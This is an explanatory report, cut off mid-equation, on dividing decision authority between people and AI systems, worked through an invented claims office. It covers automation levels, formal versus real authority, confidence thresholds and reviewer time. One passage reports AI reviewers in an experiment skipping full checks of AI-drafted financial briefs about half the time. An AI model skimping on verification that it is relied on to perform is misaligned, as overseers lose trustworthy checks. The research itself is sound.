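# Human oversight in organisations: how decisions are divided between people and AI systems, and why the division is hard to reverse

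## What organisations divide between people and AI systems

Many organisations now leave some of their decisions to software. An insurer's AI system may read a claim and propose a payment, and a hospital's may rank the patients waiting for a scan. Someone in the organisation must then decide how much the system does, how much a person does, and what the person can do when a result looks wrong. The person's part is usually called "human oversight". Konsynski, Kathuria and Karhade (2024), in *Cognitive Reapportionment and the Art of Letting Go*, observed that AI systems already priced products, routed traffic and managed inventory, while people still typically hired employees and set corporate strategy. They expected this division to blur as AI systems took on more complex decisions.

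These organisations divide decision authority, which is the power to settle a matter so that others act on the result. This authority applies to particular actions. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams that include AI systems, separates permission to propose, recommend, approve, execute, stop and escalate, and an actor may hold some of these permissions and lack others. A small change in procedure can therefore move a lot of authority. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that recommends how to allocate work. In one workplace, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In another, the same software makes the same recommendations, but they apply by default and an employee who wants something different must justify it.

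### An invented claims office

An insurance claims office is a convenient worked example because it makes the same kind of decision thousands of times and its managers can count the mistakes. The office described below and all its figures are invented.

The office decides 10,000 claims a month. Its 40 examiners each work 150 hours a month and handle 250 claims, which leaves 36 minutes per claim. Each examiner costs $75,000 a year, for a total of $3 million a year, or $25 a claim. Ordinary claims, such as a cracked windscreen with a receipt, make up 80% of the total. The other 20% are unusual, with conflicting documents or a policy clause that rarely comes up. The examiners wrongly decide 6% of the ordinary claims and 16% of the unusual ones. The office is considering an AI system that would wrongly decide 2% of the ordinary claims and 22% of the unusual ones.

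| Invented figures, per month | Claims | Errors if examiners decide all | Errors if the AI decides all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8,000 | 480 | 160 |
| Unusual | 2,000 | 320 | 440 |
| Total | 10,000 | 800 | 600 |

A manager who looked only at the bottom row would hand every claim to the system, including the 2,000 that it handles worse than people do.

### From a list of strengths to the stages of a decision

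The problem of dividing work between people and machines is older than AI. In *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system*, Fitts (1951) and nine co-authors sought a general way to divide responsibility between people and machines in air traffic control. Their report contains eleven statements that engineers now call the Fitts list. The group thought humans were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. They thought machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, doing repetitive routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and computation, and doing many things at once.

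Taken literally, the list implies that organisations should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. Fitts's group was more careful, warning that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". That warning has held up better than the list, since software now perceives patterns and recalls facts from very large stores. The engineering researchers de Winter and Dodou (2011) still defend the list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They treat it as a theory of why automation happens, which only has to hold roughly, rather than as a method for designing a particular workplace.

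Critics object to the comparison itself. In 1997 Sarter and colleagues coined the phrase "substitution myth" for the belief that a machine can take over a human task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) applies the same criticism to AI tools for designers. An examiner who stops assessing claims and starts checking a system's assessments has a different job, which can go wrong in different ways. *The generative paradox* (2026) adds that today's division of tasks affects which abilities people keep. The invented error rates above are a small Fitts list. They show who does better now, working alone, and they may change once the office acts on them.

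The list also allows only two answers for each task, person or machine. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, needed something in between. They were writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about underwater vehicles with mechanical arms, which a person operates from a distance. Human divers were reaching the depths at which the work became too dangerous, and nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could do unfamiliar jobs alone, so the operator and a computer had to share the work. The scale of automation that came out of this research has ten levels. In a shortened modern wording, with a claims examiner in the operator's place, they are:

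1. The computer gives no help.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the examiner approves.
6. The computer gives the examiner a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the examiner.
8. The computer acts and informs the examiner only if she asks.
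9. The computer acts and informs the examiner only if its own rules call for it.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the examiner.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a decision into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, which a single scale for the whole decision doesn't show. In the claims office, gathering information means collecting the policy, the photographs and the repair estimate. Analysis means working out what the repair should cost and whether the claimant's account is consistent. The office then chooses to pay, refuse or ask for more information, and carries out that choice by sending the payment or a letter.

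Under this scheme, two offices that call themselves "AI-assisted" may divide their work very differently. One might automate the gathering and the payment almost completely and leave the thinking to examiners. The other might have examiners collect the documents by hand and then accept whatever assessment the software produces. The scheme also partly accommodates Fitts's critics, because Parasuraman and colleagues held that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it.

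### In the loop and on the loop

Policy documents mostly use two shorter labels. *Human in the loop* means that a person must act before the system's output takes effect. The Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), uses the phrase for arrangements in which the AI suggests and a person validates or corrects before anything happens. *Human on the loop* means that the system acts while a person watches and can intervene. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes this person as a supervisor who steps in only when necessary.

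On the ten-level scale, the boundary falls between levels 5 and 6. If the examiner does nothing, a claim waits at level 5 but is paid at level 6. With a quarter of the examiners off sick, an office at level 5 therefore has a backlog, while an office at level 6 has made payments that nobody has looked at. At levels 8 and 9, "on the loop" overstates the person's role, since they may not hear that the system has acted.

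The term "human in the loop" is not used consistently. An expert group advising the European Commission, whose definitions appear in *Human Agency and Oversight*, defined it as the *capability* for human intervention in every decision cycle, and remarked that this is often neither possible nor desirable. An office that gave examiners a veto button on every claim would meet this definition even if no examiner ever pressed it. The stricter sense, which requires a person to approve each decision, is also easier to verify because an auditor can look for an approval on each file.

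Even the strict sense does not establish how much the approval is worth. The law firm DLA Piper points out that a governance document may place a person "in the loop" while the actual workflow gives that person little time.

### Formal and real authority

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over what is decided. They were writing about human hierarchies. For example, shareholders have rights over a board of directors that they barely control in practice, and top executives often rubber-stamp projects that their divisions propose.

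In their model a principal (the boss) holds formal authority and an agent (the subordinate) proposes a project. Neither knows at first what the possible projects are worth. The principal finds out with probability E, and a higher E costs her more effort, g(E). If she finds out, she picks the project she likes best, which is worth B to her. If she does not, her best course is to approve the agent's proposal, because a choice of her own, made in ignorance, could easily be worse. The agent has a proposal to make with probability e, and on average it is worth a fraction α of B to her. The fraction α measures how well the agent's preferences match hers. Her expected payoff is

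EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E).

The middle term covers the cases in which the agent has real authority: the principal signs, but the agent's proposal determines the outcome. She adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in, which happens where

(1 − αe)B = g′(E).

The left side is what she gains by knowing instead of trusting. It shrinks as the agent becomes more dependable.

Here the examiner is the principal and the AI system is the agent. The system has a proposal for every claim, so e equals 1. If a wrong decision is worth nothing, α is the chance that the proposal is right. With the office's invented figures, the gain from investigating is then 0.02B for an ordinary claim and 0.22B for an unusual one, eleven times as much. An examiner who behaves as the model predicts will hardly look at a claim she thinks is ordinary. She and her colleagues sign all 10,000 decisions a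 month, but if they properly investigate one claim in ten (another invented figure), the system's proposals decide 9,000 of them.

Even diligent examiners stop looking because the system is usually right, so their authority tends to become purely formal as the system improves. The model also assumes that a principal who succeeds in informing herself learns the truth, but examiners who decide for themselves still get 6% or 16% of the invented claims wrong.

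Aghion and Tirole identified several conditions that shift real authority to subordinates while the boss keeps the right to decide. A boss with many subordinates has less attention for each. When delay is costly, she investigates only briefly, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she does not investigate at all. An examiner with a long queue and a daily target faces both pressures. Under their "contingent delegation", which resembles a human on the loop, the subordinate starts without approval and the boss can stop the project later at a cost. She then overrules only when the loss is large enough to justify that cost, so smaller mistakes stand.

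One part of the theory does not apply to AI systems. In a human hierarchy, the boss's inattention has a benefit, because subordinates put less effort into finding good projects when they expect her to overrule them. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-designed firm always overloads its managers somewhat, to make their promise not to interfere credible. An AI system does not try harder when the examiner leaves it alone, so overloading the examiners saves wages but reduces control without increasing initiative.

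Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off. For example, an office may automate the first two of the four stages and reserve the third, choosing, for its examiners. An examiner who sees only a summary will then choose based on what the software put in it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* warns that a human checkpoint can become ceremonial in this way, and that the person may then carry responsibility for outcomes she could not meaningfully control. Supplying explanations or confidence scores is not a reliable solution, since such information has not consistently improved the joint performance of people and systems.

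Real authority is hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggested counting how often a boss overrules her subordinates and correcting for proposals they withhold because they expect to be overruled. With an AI system, the count is ambiguous because a low number is equally consistent with an accurate system and an inattentive examiner.

Researchers also differ in how they apply the distinction between formal and real authority. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) links the AI's superior information to potential formal authority and the worker's grasp of context to real authority. For Aghion and Tirole, by contrast, better information gives a subordinate real authority, and their version is more useful for finding out who controls a decision. Espinal Maya's literature review does show how little direct evidence there is on the allocation of decision authority. Only 14 of the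 120 papers on AI and work addressed it directly, though most of the 120 concerned the "Industry 5.0" programme for human-centred manufacturing, so the search may have missed relevant work in other fields.

### What the claims office has to settle

Suppose the invented office buys the system and considers keeping its examiners as approvers. It has to settle who should decide which claims. The system has a lower error rate on ordinary claims and the examiners have a lower one on unusual claims, but claims are not labelled ordinary or unusual when they arrive, and a mistake on one may do far more harm than a mistake on another.

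A human check may not work, because an approval on a file does not show whether anybody read it. People are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking.

If the office discovers after three years that the system handles unusual claims badly, it will need people who can still decide those claims. By then it may face lock-in, in which changing course is so difficult or expensive that a worse arrangement persists.

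## Choosing which decisions to give to the system

The invented claims office knows how often its examiners and the AI system would each get a claim wrong, so it can start by comparing the accuracy of four arrangements. The examiners can decide every claim, or the system can. An examiner can decide each claim after seeing the system's proposal. Or the office can sort the claims by kind and send each kind to whichever side decides it more accurately.

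Examiners alone make 800 errors a month, and the system alone makes 600. When the work is split, the system decides the 8,000 ordinary claims and gets 160 wrong, while the examiners decide the 2,000 unusual ones and get 320 wrong. The total is 480 errors, a fifth fewer than the system makes alone.

These error rates do not measure how well examiners would decide if they saw the system's proposals. That depends on how many of the system's 600 errors they would correct and how many of its correct proposals they would wrongly change. To match the split, they would have to correct 120 more errors than they introduced.

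One weakness of the split is that the office must sort the claims before anyone has decided them. Suppose it mistakenly sends a quarter of the unusual claims, 500 a month, to the system. The system gets 110 of those wrong, the examiners get 240 of the remaining 1,500 wrong, and total errors rise to 510. This assumes that the misrouted claims are typical unusual claims, but they may be harder for the system because they look ordinary. If it got 40% of them wrong, the split would produce as many errors as the system alone.

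| Invented figures, per month | AI's errors | Examiners' errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners decide all | – | 800 | 800 |
| AI decides all | 600 | – | 600 |
| Split with perfect sorting | 160 | 320 | 480 |
| Split with 500 unusual claims misrouted, AI wrong on 22% of them | 270 | 240 | 510 |
| Split with 500 unusual claims misrouted, AI wrong on 40% of them | 360 | 240 | 600 |

### Sorting claims by confidence

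The office could sort claims by the system's confidence. Many AI systems can estimate the probability that each of their outputs is right. The office sets a threshold, such as 95%, and the system decides the claims that score above it while examiners decide the rest. Machine-learning researchers call this selective prediction. In an organisation it produces exception review, in which the system decides ordinary cases and sends the others to a person. Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate on the claims the system decides, but it also means the system decides fewer of them.

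The right threshold depends on how good the examiners are and what their time costs. Let c be the system's probability of being right about a claim, h the examiner's probability of being wrong about it, L the cost of a mistake, and k the cost of the examiner's time. The system should decide the claim when

(1 − c)L ≤ hL + k.

The left side is the expected cost of a mistake by the system. The right side is the expected cost of a mistake by the examiner, plus the cost of her time. In the invented office, her time costs $25 a claim, and on unusual claims she lowers the chance of a mistake from 22% to 16% on average. Sending her an unusual claim is worth the money only if a mistake costs more than $25 ÷ 0.06, or about $417. If a mistake costs less than that, the office would save money by letting the system decide these claims, even though it makes more mistakes on them than people do.

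A confidence threshold sends a person every claim on which the system's confidence is low, even if the person would do no better. A photograph that is too blurred for the system may be too blurred for the examiner as well. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed learning to defer, which trains the system to take account of the person's likely accuracy as well as its own. Such a system might decide the claim with the blurred photograph itself but send the examiner one on which it is fairly confident, because examiners almost never get that kind wrong. The training requires a record of examiners' decisions on many claims, together with the right answers. This record goes out of date because, once the system decides all the ordinary claims, the office stops learning how well its examiners would have decided them.

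Both methods need well-calibrated confidence scores, meaning that the system is right about 90% of the time when it gives 90% confidence, and likewise at other levels. Guo and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the networks of the time were often overconfident and that a simple rescaling of the scores corrected much of the problem. But the rescaling is based on past cases, so it may stop working when a hailstorm or a new policy wording brings in claims unlike the old ones.

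Calibration can also look good on average but be poor for the claims that matter most. In the example with 500 misrouted claims and 510 errors, the system decides 8,500 claims and gets 270 wrong, so it is right 96.8% of the time. If it gave 97% confidence on each, an auditor who checked its overall calibration would find almost nothing wrong. Yet it would be wrong on 22% of the 500 unusual claims. The office has to check calibration separately for each kind of claim, and it can do this only for the kinds it has thought to distinguish.

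### What experiments have found

Researchers often use Hedges' g to compare people, AI systems and combinations of the two. It is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means one group did better on average by half a standard deviation.

The usual reference used to be a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone (g = 0.64) but did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the losses came in decision tasks, while combinations gained in content creation. The studies from 2022–23 alone showed no overall effect. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) treats relative ability as decisive. The combination beat both the person and the AI when the person was stronger (g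 = 0.46), but fell short of the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54).

A much larger analysis by the same researchers has now superseded those figures for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) set up AI agents that find new experiments, extract the results and update the estimates. By late October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). If scores follow a bell curve, the first figure means that an average person with AI outperforms about 70% of people without it.

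An organisation choosing who should decide needs the second comparison, which rests on far less evidence. Only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, came from studies that also tested the AI alone. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces the loss to −0.20. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed work, so many of the systems in it are probably older than those an office could buy today. It also excludes simple predictive models, which an insurer might well use, and the 2024 analysis is still more relevant to those. Automating parts of the analysis seems to have introduced few errors. An AI agent from a different model family checked the work and agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions to include a paper. It found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in a sample of 30 papers.

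Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results, on both comparisons, in experiments where people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different sub-tasks. This fits the arithmetic of the claims office, but the evidence is weak. They tested many features of the experiments one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways. Dividing a task into parts is also not quite the same as dividing a pile of cases.

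Radiology offers more direct evidence on dividing cases. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, even though it did not have the history. The radiologists' assessments improved when they had the history. The AI's predictions did not help on average, because they improved assessments when the AI was confident but made them worse when it was uncertain.

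Agarwal and colleagues then compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who combines both sources of information correctly. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came from the same image. A shadow that misleads the AI may mislead the radiologist too, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, the best arrangement was to give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. Breast-screening trials have since used AI scores to decide how many radiologists read a scan.

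More recent AI systems have far outperformed people working alone. In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes an "orchestrator" that coordinates a simulated panel of clinical experts. The system chooses what to ask about the patient's history, orders tests, and revises its hypotheses as the results come in. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, according to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). Physicians were right 22% of the time without reference materials and 36% of the time with textbooks and internet searches. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

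A hospital should not simply adopt the allocation these figures suggest, because the physicians were internists and general practitioners, whereas specialists or teams usually handle such difficult cases. The Korean report credits this objection to the news site TechCrunch. But the gap on the hardest cases is 47 percentage points even when the physicians can look things up, so specialists could do far better than generalists and still do worse than the system. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

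Other professions show smaller gaps. *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?* (Kahn, 2025) describes a test in which the evaluation company Vals AI compared lawyers and AI tools on legal research. Lawyers with digital search tools had a median score of 69%, while four AI tools scored between 74% and 78%. The test left out several of the best-known legal products.

Accuracy can also vary between the stages of a single decision. Another *Science* study, summarised in epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), found that OpenAI's o1 model outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real emergency cases. But Rao and colleagues at Harvard Medical School tested language models on successive parts of a case and found them good at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possible diagnoses beforehand, according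 to HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). A hospital that used such a model might still have its doctors list the possible diagnoses, even if the model would be better than them at naming the final one.

### What accuracy leaves out

An error rate counts every mistake equally. Suppose a wrongful payment costs $200, while a wrongful refusal costs $2,000, including the claimant's loss and the complaint. Suppose also that 120 of the system's 160 errors on ordinary claims are refusals, compared with 60 of the examiners' 480. (All these figures are invented.) The system's errors then cost $248,000 a month and the examiners' errors cost $204,000, although the examiners make three times as many.

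Examiners' time on ordinary claims costs the office $200,000 a month. The office could still reduce that cost by letting the system pay claims and sending every proposed refusal to a person. The system's authority would then depend on the action it proposes as well as on the type of claim.

Mistakes also matter less if someone can undo them. The office can pay a claim that it wrongly refused, but it can't inspect a damaged car again after having it scrapped. To undo a mistake, somebody has to notice it in time. Claimants will probably complain if they receive too little, but probably not if they receive too much.

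Mistakes are easier to notice when people can check the answer. A lawyer can look up a citation in minutes. It is much harder to check whether an argument will persuade a particular judge, and a litigator whom Kahn interviewed said that such questions still require judgement gained from experience. The claims office has a similar problem with fraud. If it refuses a claim on suspicion and the claimant gives up, it may never learn whether the suspicion was right. Any error rate for these refusals is therefore partly guesswork, even when examiners make the decisions. The office would do well to investigate a sample of these refusals in full before moving such decisions to the system.

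Some decisions have no correct answer to check against. After a flood, an office may have to decide whether to first pay the people with the largest losses, the poorest claimants, or those who claimed earliest. Data can show who is in each group, but not which group should come first.

In an advertising experiment that Kahn describes, advertisements for beauty products made entirely by AI raised click-through rates by 19% in an online trial, but when people learned that AI had made the advertisements, their likelihood of buying fell by almost a third. A company can use this evidence to estimate how many sales it would lose by telling customers, but not to settle whether it owes them the information.

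Once people have made a choice of this kind, a system can apply it to thousands of cases. The danger is that a designer makes the choice without noticing. For example, the formula for the confidence threshold includes L, the harm a mistake does, so whoever sets L decides how much a claimant's loss counts.

Finally, the system may lack knowledge that nobody has written down. An examiner may know that a certain garage inflates its invoices, with nothing in the files to show it. Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, propose that companies look at what knowledge they have recorded before they give an AI system authority. They distinguish five kinds:

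- what has happened in the past
- facts and definitions that describe the company's world
- predictions of what will probably happen
- rules about what the company allows
- instructions for carrying out a task

They think industry focuses too much on past data and instructions and neglects definitions and rules. They would also consider whether the problem is routine, how serious the consequences are, how clear the goal is, and how wide the range of possible solutions is.

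Marx and colleagues apply this to two decisions in manufacturing. The first is whether the paint on a car part has a defect. The system decides this alone because the company has thousands of labelled examples, the only answers are accept and reject, and mistakes are forgivable. When a new part is introduced, the system still decides but a person checks. The second decision is where to build a factory. This choice is rare, mistakes can have serious consequences, and the relevant knowledge is scattered across sources such as national statistics, logistics models and tax rules. A system could screen locations and challenge the managers' reasoning, but Marx and colleagues think it unlikely that it would make the whole decision.

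This is a position paper, and its two cases illustrate the criteria without testing them. The radiology experiment gives some support to the point about knowledge, since radiologists did better with a clinical history that the AI never saw. It also suggests that a person can lose this advantage quickly, for example if the hospital gave the AI the history or the examiner put her suspicions about the garage on file.

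### When dividing the work changes it

The estimate of 480 errors from the split assumes that error rates stay the same once the office divides the work. This assumption relies on the substitution myth, which Dekker and Woods (2002) criticised in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* The paper's title mocks Fitts-style lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They argued that automation creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unanticipated.

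Examiners get 16% of unusual claims wrong when they spend most of the day on ordinary ones. After the split they would see only unusual claims. With the extra practice their error rate might fall to 12%, which would reduce the office's total errors from 480 to 400. But handling only difficult files might also tire them, and they might lose their sense of what a normal claim looks like. If their error rate rose to 22%, the total would return to 600, the same as before the split. Claimants might also send in more false receipts if word got around that the system pays any windscreen claim with a receipt.

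In a diagnostic study that Kahn cites, the order in which doctors and ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, worked changed the result. When ChatGPT gave an initial diagnosis and doctors then gave a second opinion, the result was better than either achieved alone. When the doctors went first and ChatGPT gave the second opinion, the result was worse than ChatGPT's own diagnosis. A designer could not have predicted both outcomes from the separate accuracy of doctors and ChatGPT. Slower changes are harder to study, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that their estimates do not establish how working with AI affects learning or the retention of skills.

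The office's error rates are still useful despite Dekker and Woods's objection. The objection applies most to the estimate of 320 errors by examiners whose job is about to change. The estimate of 160 errors by the system on ordinary claims is more reliable because no examiner takes part in those decisions, though the false receipts could still raise the number. Accuracy measured in isolation is therefore a better guide to decisions that an organisation hands over completely than to decisions that people and systems make together.

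Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how people and automation would get along, and to make the machine's activity easy to see and redirect. In the claims office, an examiner who receives a claim from the system should be able to see what it has already checked and why it passed the claim on. If she notices it is mishandling hail damage, she should be able to have all hail claims sent to people. Marx and colleagues suggest that a system should also reduce its own authority when a case falls outside its knowledge. That would help with new kinds of claim only if the system recognised them as new, which an overconfident system may not do.

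The office can also test the split before adopting it, by running it with a few examiners for three months and checking whether the error rates stay near 2% and 16%. If it then adopted the split, it could still send a random 5% of ordinary claims to examiners without showing them the system's answer. Those 400 claims a month would cost $10,000 in examiners' time and add about 16 errors, because examiners get 6% of ordinary claims wrong and the system gets 2% wrong. In return, the office would know its examiners' current error rates on ordinary claims, and the sample would include some of the unusual claims that the system had wrongly treated as ordinary.

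## Choosing the human's role and allowing time for it

Once the office has decided which claims go to the system, it has to choose among five roles for people. A person can decide with the system's advice, approve each output, handle exceptions, check a sample afterwards, or set limits in advance and hear appeals. In the first two roles, a person acts before the office settles any claim. In the other three, the system settles at least some claims before anyone has looked at them, so people can correct mistakes on those claims only afterwards.

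### Five roles

An examiner who decides with advice studies the claim herself and treats the system's proposal as one more piece of evidence. She can prevent any mistake she notices, and she can use knowledge that isn't in the file, such as her suspicions about a garage. The role suits decisions that are hard to undo, like scrapping a damaged car. It is also the most expensive role, because she still does most of her old job. And bad advice can mislead her, as it did the radiologists when their AI was uncertain.

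Approving each output is only one level further along Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but the examiner starts with a decision the system has already drafted and looks for reasons to reject it. She can prevent mistakes that show up in the documents she opens, but she is less likely to notice something the draft leaves out, such as a second repair estimate. The role suits outputs that are much quicker to check than to produce, such as a payment worked out from a receipt and a price list.

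Approval also makes everyone wait, and waiting can do harm. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, is testing AI in the advance approval of several healthcare services. Federal officials say advance approval can reduce fraud and contain costs, but *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients found the trial "horrendous" and full of red tape.

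Exception review prevents mistakes only on the cases that reach a person. If the office misroutes an unusual claim and the system gets it wrong, no examiner sees the mistake. The role therefore suits work where difficult cases are easy to recognise in advance.

Checking a sample afterwards repairs a few mistakes and may prevent similar ones later. Suppose the system decides every claim and examiners decide a random 5% again, which is 500 a month. If they recognise every error in the sample, they find about 30 of the system's 600. The office also learns that the true error rate is probably between 4% and 8%, and if ten of the 30 errors involve the same type of policy, it can stop the system from deciding claims on that type. This role suits frequent, similar decisions whose mistakes the office can reverse. It works badly for rare kinds of claim, because if the office gets 40 boat claims a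 month, the sample contains only about two.

People who set limits in advance make rules instead of deciding individual cases. For example, they might let a system pay claims up to $5,000, but never refuse one, and make it stop if a day's payments exceed a set total. If the software enforces them properly, these limits prevent whole classes of mistake without anyone having to notice individual cases. The role suits decisions that are too fast or too numerous for a person, such as blocking suspicious card payments. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) similarly says that taking people out of the loop is most appropriate where they lack the expertise, local knowledge or reaction time to respond well.

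Within the limits, mistakes stand until somebody appeals, and claimants who received too little may not know it. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) describes a lawsuit claiming that about 80% of appeals against denials by the US health insurer Cigna succeeded. That is not the error rate for all denials, since customers with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. It also leaves out customers who had a good case but gave up.

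An office can combine these roles. The claims office might bar the system from refusing claims, send unusual claims to examiners, and check a sample of the ordinary claims that the system pays.

### The time each role needs

The roles require very different amounts of work. The table assumes that advice saves the examiners no time, that sorting is perfect, and that 300 claimants appeal each month.

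| Invented figures, per month | Claims a person handles | Minutes each | Hours | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding with advice | 10,000 | 36 | 6,000 | 40 |
| Approving each output | 10,000 | 12 | 2,000 | 13.3 |
| Handling exceptions | 2,000 | 36 | 1,200 | 8 |
| Checking a 5% sample | 500 | 36 | 300 | 2 |
| Hearing appeals (limits set separately) | 300 | 60 | 300 | 2 |

Suppose the office chooses approval so that a person signs every decision. At 12 minutes a claim, it needs about 13 reviewers. If it keeps only five, they have 750 hours a month, or 4.5 minutes a claim. They could review 3,750 claims properly and sign the other 6,250 unread, or they could spend 4.5 minutes on each claim, which may be enough to read the system's summary and open one document. Either way, the reviewers have formal authority over all 10,000 claims, but the system has real authority over most of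 them.

Agreeing is also quicker than disagreeing, so a reviewer with a daily target falls further behind every time she finds a mistake. Suppose a reviewer who rejects a proposal needs 20 minutes to write up her own decision. If the five reviewers corrected all 600 of the system's errors, the write-ups would take 200 hours and leave 3.3 minutes to review each claim.

The Cigna lawsuit concerns much shorter times. The news organisation ProPublica reported that the company's doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months, averaging 1.2 seconds on each, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. The suit also alleges that one doctor rejected 60,000 claims in a month, which would allow nine seconds for each if she spent 150 hours on nothing else. Cigna called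 the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory".

These remain allegations. A federal judge let part of the case proceed on 31 March 2025 (NFP, *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed*, 2025). Courthouse News reported that he relied on Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. The case was still pending in August 2026, when the parties filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

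The claims office could use its five reviewers better if they no longer had to sign every file. At 12 minutes per claim, they could check all 2,000 unusual claims, which contain 440 of the system's 600 errors, and still have time for 1,750 ordinary ones. The office would need a way to recognise the unusual claims, as it would under any plan that focuses limited review time on the claims most likely to contain errors.

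The office can also work out whether a check is worth its cost. Twelve minutes of a reviewer's time costs $8.33. If reviewers correct half the errors they see and introduce none (an invented and generous assumption), checking pays only when a mistake costs more than about $833 for an ordinary claim, or $76 for an unusual one. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave AI reviewers a similar problem with AI-drafted financial briefs. When 5% of the drafts contained an error, a full check took 27 minutes and skipping it lost an expected 30. With the two options this close, the AI reviewers checked every line 54% of the time. The experiment did not test people, but it illustrates how a reviewer can reasonably skip checks.

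Time estimates should include the work that AI creates. Recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) often said generative AI created as much labour as it saved. One still ran manual searches to find the best candidates, and another had more irrelevant applications to read. Estimates should also account for the variety of cases each person reviews. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2017) asked what happens if people's judgement gets worse as they monitor more kinds of situation. If it does, 12 minutes may be enough for a reviewer who sees only car claims but too little for one who also handles floods and thefts.

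### Why a reviewer with enough time may not use it

A reviewer given 12 minutes for a claim can still spend only two on it. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to this problem. In the adapted model, the office is the boss and chooses whether the examiner or the system has the final say.

The choice is among several "projects", which in the claims office are ways of handling a claim. One is best for the office, which gets B from it while the examiner gets βb. Another is best for the examiner, who gets b while the office gets αB. She might prefer a quick settlement where the office would prefer a full investigation. The fractions α and β are the shares of their best payoffs that the office and the examiner, respectively, get from the other's preferred project. A further project would hurt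 both sides so much that neither would choose without knowing the payoffs, and doing nothing is worth zero to both.

At first nobody knows which project is which. The system finds out with probability E, at no extra cost, and everyone knows E. The examiner finds out with probability e, which depends on her effort and costs her g(e). Events then follow in this order:

1. The office gives the final say to the examiner or the system.
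2. The examiner chooses how much effort to make.
3. The side without the final say reports what it has found.
4. The side with the final say chooses a project.

If the examiner has the final say, she chooses her own favourite when she has found it. Otherwise she accepts the system's proposal, if it has one. The office then expects

eαB + (1 − e)EB

and the examiner expects

eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e).

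If the system has the final say, it chooses the office's favourite whenever it can, and the examiner's findings matter only when it can't. The office then expects

EB + (1 − E)eαB

and the examiner expects

Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e).

She works until a little more effort would cost her as much as it brings in. Call her effort x when she has the final say and y when the system has it. Then

(1 − Eβ)b = g′(x) and (1 − E)b = g′(y).

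Since β is at most 1, x is at least as large as y. She works harder with the final say because her findings then always count. A better system, with a higher E, reduces her effort in both cases.

Comparing the office's two payoffs shows that it should give the examiner the final say when

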